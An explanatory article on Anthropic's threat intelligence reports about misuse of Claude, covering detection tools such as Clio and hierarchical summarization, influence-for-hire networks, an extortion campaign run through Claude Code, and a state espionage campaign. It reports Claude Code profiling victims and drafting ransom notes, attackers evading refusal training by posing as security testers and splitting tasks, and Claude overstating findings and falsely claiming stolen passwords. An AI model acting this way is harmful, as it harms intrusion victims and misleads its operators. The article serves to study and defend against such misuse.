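# Anthropic's threat intelligence reports and its enforcement against misuse of Claude

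## What are these reports, and how does Anthropic find and ban a user?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of language models. People can use Claude by chatting with it at Claude.ai, by connecting other software to it through an interface called the API, or through Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands and work through long tasks. Since April 2025, Anthropic has published reports on people who used these products for extortion, espionage, covert propaganda and other harm, and on how it responded, in most cases by closing their accounts.

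Anthropic can close an account because Claude runs on servers the company controls. Every request and response passes through them, so Anthropic can check the traffic, search the records it stores and stop serving a customer. The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot cut off a user this way. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic adds that it sees some operations unusually early. A social network tends to detect a propaganda campaign when the posts are already circulating, while Anthropic may see the operator choosing targets and drafting text. Anthropic cannot see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude. Its visibility is also limited where a service runs on "zero data retention" terms, under which the provider does not store the content of requests. According to Anthropic, one platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic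 does not offer Claude used such a service in 2026 to hide what its users were asking.

Anthropic cites its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude, as the ground for most bans. Among other things, the policy forbids designing weapons, profiling people without their consent and running coordinated networks of fake accounts. A separate Supported Regions Policy bars use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and lets Anthropic remove someone without proving bad intent. In May 2026 the company banned researchers who had used Claude to redesign toxins and to catalogue venom compounds. Its stated reason was that they were evading the regional restrictions, and it did not claim that they meant harm.

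Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the Usage Policy and runs the automated enforcement, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Its Threat Intelligence team investigates the serious cases and writes the reports.

### The series, from April 2025 to September 2026

The first report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), came out on 23 April, although its full title includes "March 2025". It covers four cases: a commercial influence operation with more than a hundred social media accounts, someone collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, a recruitment scam aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a novice building malware beyond their own skill. In the last three cases, Anthropic had not confirmed any successful use of the work.

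Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) expanded this to ten case studies, most of them about crime for money. The cases include an extortion campaign run through Claude Code, ransomware for sale, and North Koreans holding remote jobs under false identities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) covers a single operation.

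*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June 2026, counts behaviour across many actors, while the other reports describe a few. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches their activity to the entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic released a report that The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* called the company's most detailed account of misuse. The report covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means covertly collecting Claude's answers to train a rival model. The influence section has nine cases, compared with one in the first report. On biology, Anthropic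 wrote that it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

These reports don't measure how common misuse is. In April 2025 Anthropic called its four cases representative of broader patterns, though it had picked them because they illustrated new trends. In September 2026 it said more plainly that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the records had enough detail to classify, and they describe them as only a subset of those banned. The growth from four cases to several dozen may therefore reflect more misuse, or more investigators and a longer period, and the reports don't give enough information to separate these explanations. The closest thing to a full count is a review of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial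 state institutions, which found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Where a signal comes from

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* web page lists the team's steps, in order, as detecting, investigating, attributing, banning, strengthening the safeguards and sharing what the team learned. Detection starts with classifiers, which are mostly Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or specially trained to spot one type of violation during a conversation. When a classifier flags a violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, or in a few cases it can stop the reply altogether. Anthropic can warn users or close their accounts for repeated or severe violations.

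Some automated checks act before there is any conversation to classify. On 22 October 2024, North Korean operators opened four Claude accounts as part of a campaign that security researchers call "Contagious Interview", which sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests containing malware. Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 report that it detected and banned the actor immediately, though the automated system banned only two of the accounts, and the operators abandoned the other two without entering a prompt. Anthropic probably detected them because they used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already published. Since the operators never asked Claude for anything, Anthropic's list of what they might have wanted is a guess based on the campaign's earlier behaviour.

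Classifiers score one exchange at a time, which is a weakness against larger operations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page. The user may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and it is impossible to know which from a single request.

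Sumers and colleagues' answer was to summarise twice. A model first condenses each exchange, however long, into a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) recording what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these notes in one prompt and writes a report on the user's activity, grading how harmful it looks and citing the exchanges behind that judgement. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it looks worrying, the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Anthropic staff who compared the notes with the original exchanges rated 96% of the notes accurate enough to judge harm by. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically listed such attempts. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour the team had seen among real users at that point was advertising spam on online marketplaces.

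### Clio, and what it means for privacy

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", looks for patterns across very many users, whereas hierarchical summarization usually examines one user in depth. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Clio*. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out private details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm called k-means uses them to sort the descriptions into groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details, and a final check removes any group whose summary still contains some. The analyst sees the remaining groups as a map of topics.

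In a test on 19,476 invented chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio is useful for enforcement because it can reveal coordinated activity across accounts. With its help, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude.ai to produce spam for search engines.

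Clio also led the company to a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but relied on Claude to write malware, some of it disguised as Zoom or cryptocurrency software. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that someone might already be deploying the malware. Detection by pattern can therefore come after the code is already circulating. Anthropic did not explain how a tool that discards small groups can point to one person. Most likely, the developer's chats fell into a larger group about malware, which staff then examined.

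Banning a user requires going from a usage pattern back to an account, which changes the privacy question. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for customers, links automatic anonymising to research and the study of overall usage. Hierarchical summaries, however, are personal from the start because they describe what a particular user has been doing. They are protected by restricted access. Only the Safeguards team uses the system, and the summaries fall under the same access rules as the original conversations.

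Tamkin and colleagues reported that an audit of 5,000 conversations on the anonymous side of Clio produced no group containing private data. They offered no mathematical guarantee of privacy and relied on several imperfect layers of protection, so that one could catch what another missed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could get through all the layers at once. They ran their own copy of Clio on a mix of real chats and invented medical ones, and planted conversations designed to make the published summaries reveal a particular person's illness. Knowing only that person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no false identifications. The share of vulnerable chats fell as the total number of chats grew.

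Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and listed mitigations it was exploring. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, and reported that hired testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit had not considered their attacker, who knows about a study and plants conversations in it. The objection seems fair, because publishing more summaries gives such an attacker more to read. The objection applies much more to published research than to enforcement, where the attacker would never see the output.

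### Hunting by hand, and tips from outside

Anthropic's investigators find some actors only by searching for them. They compare an account's behaviour with normal use, check outside reporting against the company's own records and watch the forums and messaging channels where criminals talk. This is how they found an actor who had used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets, in work that involved 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE catalogue. The actor appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic judged the operation to be Chinese from its language, methods and choice of targets, and cited no outside confirmation of the break-ins. Nine months is a long time for such a broad campaign to run on a monitored service. Anthropic mentions new detection systems, extra monitoring and notice to the authorities,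 but not a ban. Investigators also found the extortion case in the same report through this kind of search.

Other investigations begin with a tip from outside Anthropic. INPACT, the group behind the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Anthropic calls this user GTG-04001, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for actors it has seen abusing AI. The user ran the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner. The user wrote pro-Russian and anti-French stories with Claude, along with staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scoring sheets that fed into decisions about whom to dismiss. The user also forged government documents. Claude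 refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and the user turned to anonymous sourcing instead. Anthropic wrote that INPACT had independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tipped off Anthropic about a Kenyan case (GTG-54004) after seeing repeated violations on its own platform. One person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts meant to pass for spontaneous public opinion, many of them praising the energy minister for halting a rise in electricity prices. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and judged that the campaign reached no real audience.

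### From suspicion to a ban

A signal is rarely enough to prove misuse, because many of the things attackers ask for also have legitimate uses. Anthropic noted that some of the requests in the security-camera case could have come from a legitimate researcher, and only the full context showed that the aim was to get into other people's devices. Investigators therefore reconstruct what the user was trying to do. They also try to identify the user, but often cannot. In one 2026 case, the company banned a person in China who was drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system, although it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation.

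Next they look for the actor's other accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce false news. Shared infrastructure can link accounts, as it did for a second group of accounts belonging to a Chinese contractor who monitored dissidents. In the weapons cases, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned "every account we could link to the actor", so the actor may have had others that it could not link. Stolen API keys make the search harder. A key is the secret code that lets a customer's software use Claude, so a thief's requests appear under an innocent company's name and are charged to it. Where Anthropic suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it.

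After banning a user, Anthropic uses the findings to update its filters. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its summary of the August report that, after the extortion case, it developed a classifier for that kind of activity and gave technical indicators of the attack to the authorities. After the North Korean job fraud, it improved its tools for matching known traces of attackers against activity on its platform. By September 2026, it had added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

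Anthropic decides who else to tell about a case based on who can act on it. When it banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to leak it, it contacted victims, governments and other companies. In a case involving a Chinese studio that had built more than 20 deceptive dating apps, it published the web domains so anyone could block them, but shared the publisher identities and the methods for evading app-store review only with Apple and Google.

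## What happened in the influence-for-hire and extortion cases?

In its April 2025 report, Anthropic described one operator who ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook and appeared to be selling their output to clients in several countries outside the United States. The company calls this "influence-as-a-service", meaning covert political persuasion carried out for paying clients.

The operator gave each account a persona with a political leaning. According to The Hacker News (2025), quoting Anthropic's full report, the operator also kept structured records of each persona's traits, past activity and themes to keep the persona consistent across both platforms. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. Claude wrote any comments in the persona's voice and native language. It also wrote prompts for two image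 generators. The operator's instructions were to reply with humour or sarcasm if other users accused an account of being a bot.

Influence-for-hire operations had used language models before. OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* (2024) described STOIC, an Israeli company that generated content about the war in Gaza and the Indian elections. Anthropic singled out as new Claude's role in choosing what the accounts did as well as writing their words. Someone running 100 accounts by hand has to read what appears in front of each one and decide what deserves a reaction, which limits how many accounts one person can run convincingly. A model removes much of that limit. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), an article about coordinated groups of AI personas, points out that investigators usually detect fake networks because the accounts behave too much alike. Personas that each respond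 to different posts in their own way may therefore be harder to detect.

Claude's decisions were narrow, however. The operator had already defined the personas, their beliefs and the clients' goals, and Claude chose actions to fit them.

The clients' themes had little in common. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others posted about energy security for Europeans or cultural identity for Iranians, backed Albanian political figures, attacked the opposition in a European country that Anthropic did not name, or praised politicians and development projects in Kenya. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic had identified at least four separate campaigns.

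Anthropic wrote that the messages were consistent with what it would expect from state-affiliated campaigns, but that it had not confirmed a link to any state. The caution is justified, because a company, political party or lobbyist with the same interests as a government could spread the same messages.

### How many people did the accounts reach?

Anthropic reported that the network "engaged with tens of thousands of authentic social media accounts" and that none of its content went viral. "Engaged with" describes what the fake accounts did, such as liking or answering real people's posts. Anthropic gave no figure for how many of those people replied, followed an account or changed their minds. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) paraphrased this as the group using Claude to "reach" tens of thousands of accounts, which sounds more like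 an audience.

The lack of viral posts also doesn't settle whether the network influenced anyone, since Anthropic judged that the operator wanted long-term engagement and had the personas promote moderate views. That approach could plausibly work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* suggests that constantly present personas can embed themselves in a community and gradually shift its discussion. A commentary from King's College London adds that cheap automation and consistent personas make continuous campaigns possible for people without a state's budget. Both sources discuss what such networks might achieve in general, but they offer no evidence that this one persuaded anybody, and Anthropic didn't claim that it had.

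The outside coverage adds little to the evidence because it started from Anthropic's account. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Anthropic's post with trade articles about the same disclosure as reports on the incident. Readers could mistake these entries for independent confirmations, although they all trace back to Anthropic.

### The French agency with 70 invented news sites

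The September 2026 report describes a similar but larger commercial operation, which Anthropic labels GTG-54002 and traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The network consisted of about 70 news sites posing as independent local newsrooms. Each had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on and spread the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

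Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The operators slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or added politics to stories that had none. They also moved stories into unrelated regions without the original context. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic saw no single ideology in the output and concluded that the network changed sides according to who was paying.

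This network was cruder than the 2025 one, and the similarities among its sites and accounts helped investigators. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. The sites shared hosting, and the operators had registered the domains from France over ten weeks. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025.

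It is less clear who paid for the work. Anthropic suspected one or more customers with a stake in the Congo–Rwanda conflict, but could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was directing it. Anthropic described a heavy focus on Congo, but counted only 318 articles on it, under 4% of the 8,913 total. Those articles generally supported the Congolese government's position. The network's followers are better evidence of a focus on Congo. In the first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to the country, and the Congo page was the most shared. Anthropic also found that the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, so much of the remaining output may have been filler to make the sites look established.

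The attribution to LKM is Anthropic's. A Radio France Internationale article, republished as PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, repeated it and noted that the agency's clients remained unidentified. Outsiders have more evidence to examine here than in the 2025 summary, because Anthropic named the company, published a sample of the sites with their X accounts, and released an identifier that ties the sites to one hosting account. Researchers can check whether the sites belong together, but confirming that LKM ran them is harder because Anthropic did not explain every step from the hosting account to the agency.

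### What a Category Two rating means

Anthropic rated GTG-54002 as Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Anthropic associates the scale with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Ben Nimmo explained how to use it in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's guide to investigating influence operations (2022). Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover wider spread, across platforms and out to real audiences. OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* describes Category Two as activity on several platforms without a breakout to authentic audiences. GTG-54002 fits that description because its articles appeared on its own websites and X accounts, and Anthropic saw no sign that they had spread further.

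The scale is useful because it distinguishes audience from output. Of LKM's nearly 9,000 articles, most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible reaction. The Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic scored Four because a station broadcast its material every day and local news outlets carried it. The existing broadcaster gave that operation an audience that LKM's invented newsrooms lacked.

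The scale doesn't measure whether anyone believed what they read, and analysts have to use judgement in applying it. Anthropic put the fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos turned up on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. But it also wrote that it had found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts, which sounds close to Category Two. The choice between the two categories may depend on whether the operator owned the channels, and Anthropic could not identify all of them. A one-step difference between two cases therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

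The same report describes a second commercial operation, GTG-84005, which Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Anthropic said the company was selling access to an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform had about a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site and voter profiles covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboards, which the operators built with Claude Code, showed likes and views in the millions for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify those numbers, and the system existed to manufacture views, so analysts need some measure other than the operators' own figures. A client shown such a dashboard, though, might reasonably think the campaign was working. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well.

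OpenAI had reported similarly small audiences in 2024, when none of the five operations in its *Threat Intel Report* scored above two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, about a campaign that used ChatGPT, judged that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations. That seems about right for the commercial cases here too. AI made articles and personas easy to produce, but getting real people to pay attention remained difficult.

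Anthropic offers another explanation for the low reach, which is that it stopped GTG-54002 before the network could build an audience. This may be partly true. But the operators set up the sites in mid-2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably had several months to find readers and mostly failed.

Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, notes in *Cheap Tricks* that researchers had predicted AI would lead to more influence actors and more outsourcing. The commercial cases fit that prediction but can't confirm it, because Anthropic chooses which cases to publish and has no count of the operators who use other models.

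### Extortion with Claude Code

The August 2025 extortion case, GTG-2002, potentially had a much more direct effect on victims. According to Anthropic, a criminal used Claude Code in a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", a term it credited to security researchers. It means giving an AI agent a broad criminal goal and letting it plan and carry out the steps. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and leave the programming to AI.

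Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into networks and copied data out of them. The stolen material included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents protected by American arms-export rules. The criminal threatened to publish the files rather than encrypting them as ransomware does, so backups, which let a victim restore encrypted files, were no defence.

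Claude's part in the extortion itself is the more unusual feature of the case. It sorted the stolen records by what they might be worth and used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It drew up "profit plans" comparing ways to make money from each victim, such as blackmailing the organisation or the individuals named in its files, or selling the data to other criminals. Then it drafted ransom notes that cited the organisation's finances, its number of employees and the regulations it might have broken. The notes gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. Searching a stolen archive for the most damaging items used to take a criminal a lot of time, so automating that step could make smaller victims worth attacking.

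Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation. It built the classifier and shared the indicators mentioned earlier, and it added a second detection method to its routine checks. It also predicted that such attacks would become more common, and a year later it reported data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group.

### How well does the extortion account hold up?

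The ransom notes, profit plan and criminal's instructions to Claude printed in the August report are reconstructions. Anthropic labelled them all "simulated" and used bracketed descriptions in place of the names and most of the figures. This is reasonable, because real notes could expose victims and give other criminals a template, but it means nobody can compare the printed text with a note that a victim received. Anthropic also identified the victims only by type, which makes it hard to match the case to a known breach.

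Anthropic wrote in its key findings that the criminal's demands "occasionally" exceeded $500,000, but in its detailed account it gave a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The higher figure might include demands made outside the notes, or one of the passages might be imprecise. These are the amounts demanded, and Anthropic did not report that any victim paid. It also wrote "potentially" before the figure of 17 organisations, so it is unclear how badly each was affected.

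Anthropic wrote in August that AI was making "both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation, and monetization", but it described a smaller role for Claude in parts of its account of the case. The criminal had given Claude Code a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, rules for prioritising targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic called the file only a guide, and said that Claude still chose how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Those choices are important, but the criminal had already decided to steal data for money and had supplied much of the plan.

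Anthropic's emphasis later changed. In November 2025, when it disclosed a state espionage campaign in which it claimed AI had acted with much greater autonomy, it described the summer's vibe hacking as still directed by humans. In September 2026, it wrote that people in its newer cyber cases had kept "the decisions that matter most to them", including choosing targets and making money from the results. The August 2025 report had credited AI with strategic decisions in three areas, including these two.

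These statements can all be true, because a person can direct a campaign while a model makes many choices within it, and the 2026 comment concerns different attackers. Still, the August wording probably makes Claude sound more independent than it was. A safer description is that Claude did much of the work and made many operational choices under a criminal's direction. That direction doesn't make the case less serious. Anthropic noted in 2026 that a human had directed every step of the operations behind several of the worst compromises.

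Anthropic also wrote that AI assistance lets one operator have the impact of a whole criminal team. Testing that claim would require knowing the attacker's uplift, meaning how much more harm they could do with AI than without it. The August account has no comparison with the same person's earlier attacks, or with a similar criminal working without Claude. Seventeen organisations in a month is a fast pace for one person, which makes a large uplift plausible but doesn't show how large it was.

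### False employees and ransomware for sale

Two other cases in the August report concern people who seemed to lack the skills their work required. Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to invent professional backgrounds, prepare for interviews and then do the remote technology jobs they had obtained under false identities. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job. The FBI estimates that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes. Anthropic concluded that the workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that the regime therefore no longer depended on years of elite training. The simulated examples do suggest that some of their questions were very basic. But chat records can't establish what the workers could have done without help, and those who needed the least help would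 have left the fewest records.

The second case involves GTG-5004, a seller in the UK who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller claimed the products were for education and research only. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or the evasion features without Claude. This inference has the same weakness as the one about the North Korean workers. The evidence for the sales effort is stronger, because Anthropic reproduced the seller's forum advertisements, which other investigators could look for. Anthropic did not say how many copies the seller sold or whether any buyer used one in an attack. It banned the account and added new ways to detect people uploading, modifying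 or generating malware on its platform.

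## Did Claude carry out most of a state espionage campaign?

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying operation and said Claude had carried out most of it. It labelled the operators GTG-1002 and identified them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The Verge Today, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, said four victims lost sensitive data.

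If this account is accurate, Claude probably carried out most of the individual steps in the break-ins. Whether it carried out most of the campaign is much less certain, because people built the system that gave Claude its tasks, and Anthropic's figures appear to exclude that work.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article republished by The Star, pointed out that the report did not explain how the company had noticed the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave a partial explanation at a congressional hearing on 17 December. In the transcript, the House Committee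 on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that an automated check had alerted human investigators within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. That was far quicker than in the nine-month Vietnamese case, but the group still had time to get into several networks.

### How the operators and Claude divided the work

The operators built a software framework around Claude Code and chose the targets. For each target, the framework broke the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. Once a person had approved the next stage, Claude tried to break in. When it succeeded, it collected passwords, moved to other systems on the network and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

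People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six such decision points. Claude documented its progress, so the operators could resume an attack days later. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got around the training by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Representative Seth Magaziner said at the hearing that a request to find weaknesses in a system should be flagged instantly, but real security testers make the same request every day.

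Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made false claims, such as having obtained passwords that did not work or having discovered information that was already public. According to Anthropic, the operators therefore had to check everything Claude claimed, which remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that these errors might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, a commentary written within a day of the report, put the success rate at roughly 10–17% and noted that good defences could also explain it. Anthropic published too little about the failed attempts to tell which explanation is right.

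### Where "80 to 90 percent" comes from

Anthropic's best-known claim is that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company inferred this from the operation's tempo, number of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. It argued that the group had kept up several requests per second, which no person could do by hand. Claude had also taken in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

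This is good evidence of automation, but weaker evidence about who made the decisions. A simple script can send several requests per second. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had spread its work over many accounts, each using separate copies of Claude, so the overall rate may combine many slower sessions. A person who wanted short summaries of long files would also produce a lot of input and little output.

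Anthropic's post initially overstated the request rate as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and noted the correction. The full report gives the lower rate, so the mistake was probably in the summary and not in the analysis behind the estimate. Before the correction, SC Media had repeated the wrong number and asked how the group could have paid for so much use without attracting attention.

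The company has also been inconsistent about what the percentage measures. The full report applies it to "tactical" work, while the shorter post applies it to the whole campaign. Graham described it at the hearing as a share of the work that had previously required humans. Claude could have done 90% of the tactical work without doing 90% of the whole campaign or 90% of the work that had previously required humans.

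Two examples in the report allow a rough check. Each gives a range for how long Claude worked and how long a person spent reviewing and approving the results.

| Task | Claude's time | Human time | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | about 1–14% |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | about 1–14% |

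In the first row, the human share of the time ranges from 2 minutes out of 242, using the shortest human time and the longest time for Claude, to 10 minutes out of 70, using 10 human minutes and one hour of Claude's work. Claude's share is therefore between 86% and 99%, mostly above Anthropic's overall estimate. The overall estimate may be lower because it includes work such as setting up each attack.

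Time is a poor measure of who did the work, though. An ordinary scanning program can also run for hours while its operator does something else, and nobody would say the scanner carried out most of the attack. Ten minutes also seems short for a person to check several hours of output from a model that often invents results. Either the operators checked carelessly, or they did some of the checking at other times.

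The examples also leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part of the system and needed the most human labour. Anthropic did not say how long it took, but a made-up example shows how much it could change the human share of the work. Suppose Claude spent four hours on each of 30 targets and a person spent ten minutes on each. That is 120 hours for Claude and five for people, a human share of 4%. If one engineer had also spent a 160-hour month on the framework, the human share would be 58%. If the group then reused the framework until it had attacked 300 targets, the share would fall to about 15%, because most of the human work is done upfront.

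### Was the attack really autonomous?

Klein called the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but also told CyberScoop that it was not fully automatic. For example, after Claude surveyed a target, a person had to review the results before it could test the target's defences. Anthropic mainly compared the operation with the GTG-2002 extortion case.

Some security professionals doubted even this more limited claim. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, said he refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. He asked, in comments to Ars Technica that TechRadar repeated in *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. He misread the figure, which was Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, not of how often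 that work succeeded, and most of the attacks failed.

Tentler's broader doubt is reasonable, since Claude often fails at complicated tasks for ordinary users too. But the attackers had a purpose-built framework, and other evidence suggests that such frameworks can make models much more effective. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, told the House Committee on Homeland Security about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT earlier in 2025 to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. These experiments make Anthropic's account plausible, but they can't confirm what GTG-1002 did.

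Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that Claude had played a large role but questioned how large. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and described the operation as a hybrid, in which AI coordinated the tasks under human direction. She thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details credible but thought the overall story was probably overstated. "Hybrid" seems the best description and fits most of what Anthropic reported.

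Another complaint was that the attack contained nothing new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic largely agreed. Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques, and the report says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools.

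Anthropic answers that the scale was new. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people, and Graham described it as ten people's work managed by one operator. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, similarly told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the worrying part was the AI's role in coordinating them. However, the ten-person figure is preliminary, and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate. A fair comparison would be with skilled operators using conventional automation, and the work might take far fewer than ten of them.

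Anthropic also argued that the use of common tools was a warning, because less experienced groups might now be able to mount similar attacks. That claim is harder to reconcile with Klein's description of the framework as difficult to build. A less skilled group would need to get a finished framework from someone else, or wait for models that need less support.

### What could outsiders check?

Reports on computer intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own systems for the same attacker. Anthropic published none with its November 2025 report on GTG-1002. Beaumont concluded that the report contained no intelligence that defenders could act on. Murray pointed out that an organisation that suspected it was a victim could not use the report to find out. He contrasted it with an advisory on Chinese state espionage from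 American and allied cyber agencies, which included detailed indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. According to Graham, these included other leading AI developers. For organisations with such agreements, this reasonably answers the complaint that the company was withholding help. But private sharing didn't help anyone else, and independent researchers still couldn't test the account. Anthropic did publish indicators for some cases in its September 2026 report.

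Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted more detail. She asked which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had intervened, and how reliable the results were. The report describes the approval points and the kinds of errors Claude made, but it doesn't include the number of errors or how often a person sent Claude back to redo something. Anthropic could have published those totals without revealing prompts that other attackers might copy.

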